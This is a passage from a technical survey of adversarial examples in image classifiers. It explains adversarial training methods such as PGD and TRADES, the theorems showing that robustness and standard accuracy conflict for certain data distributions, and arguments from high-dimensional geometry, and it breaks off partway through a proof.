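# Robustness and accuracy in image classifiers: the trade-off theorems and the record of adversarial training

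## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the two kinds of accuracy

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights so that the network labels example pictures correctly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Since 2017 the main remedy has been adversarial training, which means training the network on pictures altered to fool it. This makes networks harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Since 2018 theorists have proved results about when this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

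### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep networks and named it. Given a picture and a wrong label, they searched for the change of smallest Euclidean length that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimizer, which succeeded on every picture and network they tried. AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labeled a set of altered pictures "ostrich", although they looked the same as the originals to a human eye.

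Random noise of the same size does much less damage. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. The changes also carried over between networks, so the weakness could not be an accident of one training run. When two networks were trained on separate halves of the data, changes computed for one and scaled up somewhat gave the other an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of equal size.

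### Budgets, norms and two accuracies

Let x be a picture, written as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, let y be its correct label, and let f(x) be the classifier's answer. An attacker adds a change δ, also a list of d numbers. Two measures of its size recur throughout the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|  (the ℓ∞ norm)

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)  (the ℓ2 norm)

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ℓ∞ budgets are written as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range.

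With (x, y) a random picture and its label, the two accuracies are

standard accuracy = P[ f(x) = y ]

robust accuracy = P[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

In practice, standard and robust accuracy are both fractions of a fixed test set. Since δ = 0 is always within the budget, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. The definition of robust accuracy assumes that no allowed change alters what the picture shows, and researchers pick budgets small enough that this should hold.

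Measuring standard accuracy takes one run through the test set. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure, because "every δ" covers infinitely many changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. An attack may miss a change that would have worked, so the count is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

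### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows the mechanism without any of the complications of a deep network. It computes a score w·x + b, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A change δ moves the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker does best by moving each value the full distance ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and every term of the sum then pushes the same way:

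largest shift = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

For a small color picture with 3,072 values, weights that are all +0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 8/255, the absolute weights sum to 30.72, so the attack shifts the score by about 0.96. If the noise changes each value by the same amount but with random signs, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The attack is more than enough to move a picture across the boundary from a score 0.5 above it, whereas the noise would need a shift of almost 29 standard deviations. With weights of this size, the attack's shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the noise's typical shift grows only with the square root of that number.

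Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker's best change lies along w, and the shift is ε‖w‖₂. With the same weights and a budget of 0.5, the shift is about 0.28. The ℓ∞ attack above has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times this ℓ2 budget.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, and tested the idea with an attack that would work only if it were roughly true. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) with respect to the pixels, then changes each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the linear attack with the gradient in place of w. With a large ε of 0.25, this single step made one of their deeper networks misclassify 89.4% of MNIST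 test digits.

They also tried an early form of adversarial training, weighting the loss equally between ordinary and attacked digits. Error under the same attack dropped to 17.9%, and in one comparison error on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training on random noise instead left the error under attack at 86% to 90%, as the linear picture would predict. But training on single-step attacks did not protect networks against stronger attacks, which take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each, so they can follow the loss where it curves.

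### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the goal before choosing a method. With θ for the network's weights and L for the loss, they look for

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over pictures and labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the worst allowed change to this picture for this network. The outer minimum is the trainer's: find weights for which even the worst change does little harm. If the resulting loss is close to zero, no attack within the budget can succeed, whatever its design.

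No one can compute an exact solution to either problem for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate a solution to the inner one with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is actually an ascent because it increases the loss. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a random starting change δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the pixels, keep only its signs, and take a step of size α: δ ← δ + α·sign(∇L).
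3. Project back into the budget. For ℓ∞ this just means clipping: an entry above ε becomes ε, and an entry below −ε becomes −ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss at the final x + δ, this time with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.

For small color images, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Later work commonly uses ten steps of that size, which is enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed interval to the other.

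Step 4 is not guaranteed to end near the true maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks, but experiments suggest that it usually does. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Another gradient-based search is therefore unlikely to do much better, though there could still be an isolated point with a higher loss that gradients do not lead to. Step 5 is not guaranteed to work either. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem. Real networks are not smooth and the maximum is only approximate, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

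The random start can decide the outcome of adversarial training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained networks with a single large attack step per picture. The trained network had a robust accuracy of 0% against a 50-step attack when that step began from the unaltered picture, and 44% when it began from a random point within the budget.

Adversarial training takes much more computing time than normal training. A normal training update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each attack step adds another of each, so an update with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times as long, or 11 times for ten steps. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, list 780 minutes for normal training of one network and 5,418 for the seven-step version, a factor of about 7. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial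 Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate a factor of 9 for ten steps, because they take into account that an attack step can skip the gradients for the weights. Some variants are faster, such as the one-step method of Wong and colleagues, which takes about twice as long per pass through the data as normal training.

### Three more terms

The Bayes classifier has the highest possible standard accuracy. It returns the most probable label for each picture, so it errs only when the picture leaves the label in doubt. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the classifier that minimizes error with full information about the distribution. Nobody has that information for photographs, so the Bayes classifier is a theoretical tool. Its definition does not consider attacks, and whether it is robust to them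 depends on the data.

A function g has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input: ‖g(x) − g(x + r)‖ ≤ L‖r‖. Suppose every class has a score with constant L, and the correct class's score exceeds the next highest by m. Changing the input by r can reduce this margin by at most 2L‖r‖, so no change smaller than m/(2L) can alter the classification. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on the constants for the eight main layers of AlexNet. Their product, about 790,000, is too large to give a useful guarantee, but it doesn't show that the network is vulnerable, because an upper bound can be much larger than the network's actual sensitivity.

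A robustness certificate is a proof, for one particular input, that no change within a stated radius alters the classifier's answer. The Lipschitz argument gives one such certificate. Randomized smoothing gives another, by replacing the classifier's answer with the one it gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) contains a formula for the safe ℓ2 radius. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the radius is about 0.64 if the classifier gives its top answer 90% of the time and the runner-up 10%. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. A certified answer can still be wrong. Under the definition of pointwise robustness in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which requires only that the prediction stay the same, a classifier that answers "cat" to everything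 is perfectly robust. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only the pictures where the answer is both provably stable and correct.

### The datasets

Nearly all the measurements come from three collections of labeled pictures. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes two of them, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain color pictures 32 pixels on a side. With three color values per pixel, each picture is 3,072 numbers, the figure used in the linear example. CIFAR-10 has plain classes such as airplane, bird, frog and truck, while CIFAR-100 divides the same number of pictures among a hundred classes and so has only 500 training pictures for each. The third collection, ImageNet, is much larger and contains full-size photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents the standard version, whose thousand classes include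 120 breeds of dog. The budgets below come from the RobustBench leaderboard.

| Dataset | Classes | Training pictures | Test or validation pictures | Usual budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | ℓ∞ 8/255; ℓ2 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | ℓ∞ 8/255; ℓ2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |

A robust accuracy means little without its budget, and figures for different budgets are not comparable.

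### Three facts to explain

Adversarially trained networks lose standard accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with normally trained ones of the same or similar design, and the robust models were less accurate on average on all four benchmarks. Robust accuracy has risen slowly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it went from about 46% in 2017 to about 75% in 2024, while standard accuracy on the same images came close to 100%. Most other defenses have failed against stronger attacks, many of them soon after publication.

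The loss of standard accuracy in robust classifiers, their low robust accuracy, the slow progress in raising it and the failure of some defenses are separate facts and may have separate causes. A proof that robust classifiers must give up some standard accuracy would not explain why robust accuracy is so low. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly labeled 87% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so most of the pictures it got wrong under attack were ones it labeled correctly when they were unaltered. Slow progress could equally come from a shortage of data or computing power, even if a classifier both accurate and robust exists. And a defense can fail because it hid the gradients from the attacks its designers tried, which is a mistake in testing and would happen whether or not accuracy and robustness conflict.

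## Theorems in which the data make accuracy and robustness conflict

A robust network could lose standard accuracy because its training method is poor, because it had too few training images, or because no classifier is both robust and as accurate as the best ordinary one. Theorists have proved that no such classifier exists for several artificial data distributions. In each, the classifier with the highest standard accuracy differs from the one with the highest robust accuracy. The proofs assume full knowledge of the distribution, so more data would not help.

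### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proved the best-known of these results. Their data have two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, or features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent Gaussian (normal) variables with mean ηy and variance 1

If p = 0.95, the first feature, x₁, matches the label 95% of the time. The sign of each of the other d features matches the label only 51.2% of the time if η = 0.03. Averaging these weak features cancels much of their noise, and the average has the right sign with probability Φ(η√d), where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. With d = 10,000, this probability is Φ(3), or 99.87%. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores x₁ is therefore more accurate than one that relies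 on x₁.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This moves each mean from ηy to −ηy, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The first feature, x₁, is always +1 or −1, so an attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change its sign. Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a robust feature because it still predicts the label under attacks within the budget, and they call the weak features non-robust.

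Their Theorem 2.1 extends this from the averaging classifier to all classifiers. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and ε is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

The proof uses only the attack just described. Take any classifier f, and consider the class that x₁ indicates and the class whose distribution the weak features follow. Let A be the probability that f gives the opposite answer when these two classes are the same. Let B be the probability that f gives the answer indicated by x₁ when they differ. (Both are averages over the two classes.)

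1. Without an attack, the weak features follow the correct class. With probability p, x₁ is also correct, and f errs with probability A. With probability 1 − p, x₁ is wrong, and f errs with probability B. The standard error is therefore pA + (1 − p)B.
2. Under the attack, the weak features follow the wrong class. With probability p, x₁ is correct, and f is right with probability B. With probability 1 − p, x₁ is wrong too, and f is right with probability A. The accuracy under attack is therefore pB + (1 − p)A.
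3. In the second expression, B has a coefficient p/(1 − p) times as large as in the first. The coefficient of A is (1 − p)/p times as large, which is no greater than p/(1 − p) because p is at least one half. The accuracy under attack is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error, which is at most δ.

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ attains it. Classifiers can also nearly attain the bound at higher standard accuracies. For example, one that uses x₁ on a random fifth of inputs and the average on the rest has about 99% standard and 19% robust accuracy.

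The proof holds for any form of f, so the theorem covers deep networks as well as linear classifiers. A second theorem in the same paper covers only support vector machines, a common kind of linear classifier, and compares ordinary with adversarial training on unlimited data. When η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and both accuracies equal p.

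Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assumed that no classifier exceeds 99% in both standard and robust accuracy. This assumption comes from their choice of p, the probability that the first feature matches the label. If the first feature always matched, a classifier using it alone would have perfect standard and robust accuracy, and the two would not conflict.

### Two Gaussian classes

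Theorem 2.1 covers only budgets of at least 2η and does not say how the best classifier changes as the budget grows. An exact answer is known for purely Gaussian data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) starts from the fact that if an attacker can move an input from each class to the same point, any classifier must get at least one of the two wrong. It proves that for two equally common classes, the lowest possible robust error is half the largest share of the two classes that can be paired in this way.

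Now let class y have mean yμ, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every coordinate, and suppose that every μᵢ is zero or positive. (If one is negative, flip the sign of that coordinate.) Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the best robust classifier answers with the sign of w·x, where

wᵢ = max(μᵢ − ε, 0)

The weight vector w is the mean with each coordinate moved toward zero by ε, stopping at zero. The best robust accuracy is Φ(‖w‖₂).

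To see why no classifier can do better, let the attacker move coordinate i toward the other class by ε, or by μᵢ if that is smaller. The classes then have means w and −w, and even someone who knows the attack cannot tell two such Gaussians apart more often than Φ(‖w‖₂). To see that the linear classifier gets this far, recall that an ℓ∞ attack shifts a linear score by at most ε‖w‖₁. Its robust accuracy is therefore

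Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ )

Wherever wᵢ is nonzero, it equals μᵢ − ε, so the numerator is the sum of the wᵢ² and the fraction equals ‖w‖₂. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) extends this result to classes of unequal size.

Suppose the mean μ has one coordinate equal to 2 and 400 equal to 0.15, with ε = 0.3. The best standard classifier uses μ as its weights. Since ‖μ‖₂² = 4 + 400 × 0.0225 = 13, its standard accuracy is Φ(√13), or 99.98%. The attack shifts its score by 0.3 × (2 + 60) = 18.6, more than the average score of 13, so its robust accuracy is only Φ(−5.6/√13), or 6.0%. The best robust classifier shrinks each coordinate of μ toward zero by 0.3, stopping at zero, so its weights are 1.7 on the strong coordinate and 0 on the other 400. Its standard accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%, and its robust accuracy is Φ(1.7), or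 95.5%.

The same formulas give the result for smaller budgets:

| Budget ε | Best standard classifier: standard / robust | Best robust classifier: standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.98% / 97.0% | 99.92% / 98.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.98% / 84.8% | 97.7% / 96.8% |
| 0.30 | 99.98% / 6.0% | 97.7% / 95.5% |

At a budget of 0.10, the conflict hardly matters because robustness lowers standard accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. The reduction reaches 2.3 points at 0.15, where the last of the weak features drops out, and stays there until the budget is large enough to erase the strong feature too. A proof that some trade-off exists therefore doesn't establish how large it is.

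### What creates the conflict

The conflict in this example disappears if the attacker is limited in ℓ2 norm instead of ℓ∞ norm. The most harmful change then lies along μ, so it shortens the mean without changing its direction, and the same weights are best for every attack budget. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the ℓ∞ conflict to a difference in geometry between the noise and the attacker. The noise is equally strong in every direction, but an ℓ∞ attacker can move an input farther in some directions than in others, because changing 400 coordinates by a given amount has the same ℓ∞ norm as changing one.

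An ℓ2 attacker can still create a conflict if the noise is uneven. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved this for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The network receives labeled examples of a new two-class task as part of its input and then classifies one further input, without any change to its weights. Kumano considered adversarial training on many such tasks, all with Gaussian classes of the same shape but rotated at random. The theorem assumes that the attack is shorter than the mean μ and that the network has enough layers. In the limit of infinitely many tasks and infinitely many examples per task, the trained network has the best possible robust accuracy, but its standard error exceeds the minimum by a fixed positive amount unless ε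 = 0 or r = 1, where r is the number of different noise variances among the directions in which the class means differ.

The condition on r follows from the formulas for the best weights. Let λᵢ be the variance of the noise in direction i. Then

best standard weights: μᵢ/λᵢ

best robust weights: μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ)

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. If every relevant λᵢ is the same, adding τ rescales all the weights equally, which does not change any answer. If they differ, the classifier has to turn away from the directions with little noise.

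Accuracy and robustness can conflict sharply with only two features. Suppose the first has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. The second is the better predictor because its mean is three standard deviations from zero, compared with two for the first. The best standard classifier gives the second feature 15 times the weight of the first and has 99.98% standard accuracy. An ℓ2 attack of length 0.5 can push the second feature well past zero, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to 29%. The best robust classifier gives the second feature about 0.7 times the weight of the first, and has 98.6% standard accuracy and 94.5% robust accuracy. The model of Tsipras and colleagues has many vulnerable features that are individually weak, whereas this example has a single vulnerable feature that is highly predictive but has a mean smaller than the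 attack length.

Kumano also trained transformers with the usual attention mechanism on two-class tasks made from photographs. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. Both changes are in the direction the theorem predicts, but these networks had limited data and the photographs are not Gaussian, so the drop in standard accuracy could have another cause.

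Unequal class sizes can also produce a conflict. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) show this in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* for even noise and an ℓ2 attacker, a setting with no trade-off when the classes are equally common. When one class is rarer, the best classifier still compares μ·x with a threshold, but the best threshold depends on the attacker's budget. In their example the mean has length 1, the budget is 0.5 and the rare class makes up 20% of the data. The best standard threshold gives 88.8% standard and 79.2% robust accuracy, while the best robust threshold gives 86.3% and 81.4%. The robust threshold gains robustness by giving up accuracy on the rare class, of which it labels only 35% correctly without an attack, compared with 62% for the standard threshold. Always predicting the common class would give 80% on both measures.

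Dobriban and colleagues add the whole curve of best achievable pairs of standard and robust accuracy. They show that for any classifier, including a deep network, some threshold on μ·x does at least as well on both measures. The proof uses a fact about Gaussian distributions: among all regions with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when extended by ε in every direction. Extending the region of a classifier's ordinary errors in this way gives the region of its robust errors, so flat boundaries are best. Moving the threshold traces the curve, and no network or training method can do better. With three classes, the effect of robustness can be more drastic. When three Gaussian classes lie in a row and hold 35%, 30% and 35% of the data, a classifier that never predicts the middle class can be more robust than the Bayes classifier.

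Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, computed such a curve for a problem in which the output is a number rather than a class. The true relation is y = θ₀·x plus noise, the model predicts θ·x, and an ℓ2 attacker can push the prediction ε‖θ‖₂ further from the truth. Every point on the best curve has the form

θ = θ₀/(1 + γ), with γ ≥ 0

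so robustness means shrinking the true coefficients toward zero. If θ₀ has length 1, the noise has variance 1 and ε = 0.5, the most robust model keeps about 52% of each coefficient. Its average squared error under attack is 1.76, compared with 2.05 for the true coefficients, and its error without an attack is 1.23, compared with 1.00.

Javanmard and colleagues also found that the results of adversarial training approach this optimal curve as the number of training examples per coefficient grows, so in this setting the remaining loss comes from the problem and not from the training method. With few examples, adversarial training reduces the ordinary error, a pattern that Tsipras and colleagues also saw in some networks. The mechanism does not carry over directly to classifiers, because shrinking all the weights of a linear classifier with no constant term changes none of its answers. The corresponding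 Gaussian classification problem therefore has no trade-off when the classes are equally common.

### TRADES: robust error in two parts

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the idea of a trade-off into a training method, which they named TRADES. They begin by splitting the robust error in two:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

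The natural error is the error rate on unaltered inputs. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. The equation holds for every classifier and every distribution, because an attack succeeds either on an input that was already misclassified or on one that was correctly classified but close to the boundary. It does not prove that the two errors conflict, since both can be zero if the classes lie far enough apart.

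Zhang and colleagues show the conflict with a separate example. The input is a single number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between −1 and +1. The Bayes classifier labels every point correctly, so its natural error is zero. But every point is within ε of a stripe with the opposite label, so the classifier's boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs +1 has no boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

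The classes in this example do not overlap, and the conflict comes entirely from the size of the budget. If the stripes had width s, the striped classifier would have a robust error of about 2ε/s for s greater than 2ε, and no classifier would be more robust once s reached 4ε. With stripes ten times as wide as the budget, its robust error would be 20%, and there would be no trade-off. The original example also violates the usual assumption that an allowed change does not alter the correct label, because a point that moves by ε lands in a stripe with the opposite label.

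The training method replaces the two error rates with quantities that a computer can minimize by following gradients. For a network f with loss L, the aim is to minimize the average of

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures. The second compares the network's output on a picture with its output on the worst altered version, without using the correct label. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, balances the two terms. In the striped example, a β near zero gives the Bayes classifier and a very large β the constant one. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues instead has a single term, the loss on the altered picture measured against the correct label.

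Each training update begins by adding a little random noise to the picture. Without it the search for x′ could not start, because the difference between the two outputs is smallest at x′ = x and its gradient there is zero. The rest of the update follows the projected gradient procedure of Mądry and colleagues, with this loss in place of theirs.

Zhang and colleagues justify the sum with a theorem for two-class problems. It bounds how far a classifier's robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error, and it holds for a broad family of loss functions. Like the training loss, the bound has one term for accuracy and one for the difference between outputs. Zhang and colleagues also construct distributions that come arbitrarily close to the bound, which proves that no general bound of this form can be tighter. The bound may still be loose for a particular set of images.

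In practice, raising β trades standard accuracy for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered a medium-sized network's standard accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised its robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same change lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point and raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7%. These results come from one training method and one network design per dataset, so they are evidence of what TRADES achieves, not of a limit on all classifiers. The contrast between the datasets suggests that the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the data.

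### From artificial distributions to photographs

Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), begins its informal version of the trade-off theorem with "There are distributions where". All the classification results above have this form. Applying one of them to photographs requires showing that photographs have the property its proof relies on, and that property differs from proof to proof.

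| Data | Attack | Relation between the classes | What removes the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reliable feature and many weak ones | ℓ∞, ε at least 2η | The attack gives one class the weak features of the other | A reliable feature that is never wrong |
| Gaussian classes with even noise | ℓ∞ | Overlap everywhere | Nonzero mean coordinates all of the same size |
| Gaussian classes with uneven noise | ℓ2 | Overlap everywhere | Equal noise in every direction that separates the classes |
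| Gaussian classes of unequal size | ℓ2 | Overlap everywhere | Classes of equal size |
| Alternating stripes | One dimension | No overlap, but opposite labels within ε | Stripes at least 4ε wide |

Unequal class sizes are not a factor in CIFAR-10, because its ten classes are the same size. Whether the other rows apply depends on whether the classes overlap, how large ε is compared with the differences between the classes, and whether predictive but fragile features exist.

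The pairing argument of Bhagoji and colleagues implies that some robust error is unavoidable only if inputs from different classes lie within 2ε of each other. Gaussian classes always contain such pairs, because every point has some chance of coming from either class, but classes of photographs need not. Bhagoji and colleagues measured distances between real training images from pairs of classes and found the classes very well separated in the ℓ∞ norm. Dobriban and colleagues accept that their results are not comparable with those for separated classes, since a Gaussian mixture has no gap between classes and adding one would change the problem substantially.

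An attack also means something different when classes overlap. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacked input usually looks like a typical member of the other class in every weak feature. An observer who knew the distribution perfectly but was unaware of the attack would be right to give it the other label. People, however, still give a photograph the same label when its pixels change by 8 levels out of 255. If human judgment defines the correct label, the Bayes classifier's mistake in the model has no clear counterpart in photographs.

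Measured in standard deviations, the attack budget ε that the first model requires is slightly smaller than the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The weak features together reach 99.87% accuracy when η is about 3/√d. With one weak feature for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker needs ε = 2η, which is 0.11 standard deviations of the noise. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, so the usual budget of 8/255 is about 0.13 standard deviations.

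This comparison treats pixels as independent, but neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually very similar. If the 3,072 values carried only as much information as 100 independent features, η would have to be 0.3, and the attacker would need 0.6 standard deviations, almost five times the usual budget. But correlation can also help the attacker. When neighboring pixels vary together, the strength of a fine pattern, such as a faint checkerboard, varies little between pictures. A small, consistent difference between classes in such a pattern could predict the label well and still be much smaller than the budget, like the second feature in the two-feature example above. The theorems do not determine which effect is larger, because that depends on the pictures.

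**Weak features.** Tsipras and colleagues looked for weak features in real data by training linear classifiers to tell the handwritten digits 5 and 7 apart. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation, much as the Gaussian formula sets small coordinates to zero. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding weaker pixels raised its standard accuracy and lowered its robustness.

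This is good evidence that the mechanism can operate on images, though only for linear classifiers on an easy task. Some of the weak correlations may exist only in the training set. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that in a finite training set, a pixel unrelated to the label will show a small correlation by chance, and ordinary training will use it. A classifier that ignored such pixels would be just as accurate on new pictures, so the theorem requires weak features that predict the label in the whole distribution.

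The conflict in Theorem 2.1 also requires that robust features alone be insufficient for perfect accuracy. The bound constrains only classifiers whose standard accuracy exceeds p, the accuracy available from the robust feature alone. If people can label a set of photographs almost perfectly and small changes do not affect their answers, then robust features that are nearly sufficient exist, and p is close to 1. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features to which people are insensitive. They add that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks may depend on brittle features for their accuracy and lose some of it when adversarial training stops them from using those features. This second reply attributes the conflict to the networks and their training rather than to the data, so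 Theorem 2.1 does not apply to it.

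## Theorems that blame high dimension, and tests of them on real images

The conflicts in the previous section arise from particular properties of the data, such as having many weak features that an attacker can reverse. Another group of theorems, most of them from 2018, starts from the number of dimensions instead. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a small set of errors can lie close to almost every input. If images met the assumptions of these theorems, no training method could make a classifier robust without making it almost perfectly accurate. Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 indicate that this effect is not why today's networks have low robust accuracy.

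### Concentration of measure

If a round cap covers 1% of the surface of an ordinary ball of radius 1, half of the surface is more than 1.37 away from the cap, measured along the surface. That distance is a little less than a quarter of the way around the ball. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, half of the surface lies within 0.042 of such a cap, and 99% lies within 0.084.

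The difference comes from the size of the coordinates. The squares of a point's n coordinates must sum to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n, or 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions. When n is large, each coordinate of a random point is approximately Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. It has a 1% chance of being more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so the cap begins where the first coordinate reaches 2.33/√3,072, or 0.042. Half of all points have a first coordinate above zero, so they are within about 0.042 of the cap. By comparison, two random points on this sphere are usually about 1.41 apart.

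Mathematicians call this concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied it to classifiers by taking the set to be the points that a classifier gets wrong. Of all sets of a given size on the sphere, a cap is the one that keeps the rest of the sphere farthest away on average. A classifier that errs on 1% of the sphere therefore has an error within 0.042 of at least half of all points, whatever the shape of its error region. For a classifier with accuracy p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

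Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. Higher accuracy increases this distance only slowly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises Φ⁻¹(p) from 2.33 to 4.75, which roughly doubles the distance.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the bound by training networks to tell apart two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A perfect and robust classifier exists, since it only has to measure the distance from the center. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. If the errors made up one ten-millionth of the sphere and formed a cap, the average distance would be about 0.23. Across 60 networks of three designs, the average distance was close to the best possible for each network's error rate.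 On this problem, the networks were vulnerable almost entirely because they made a few errors, and the placement of those errors added little.

### Beyond the sphere

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the argument works without knowing the best shape for an error region. Suppose that every set holding at least half of the probability comes within some small distance b of more than 99% of inputs, and that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs.

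1. Expand the error region by b. If the expanded region held less than half of the probability, the inputs outside it would hold more than half, and more than 99% of all inputs would lie within b of them. Some of the errors would have to be among that 99%. But this is impossible, because every input outside the expanded region is more than b from any error. The expanded region therefore holds at least half of the probability.
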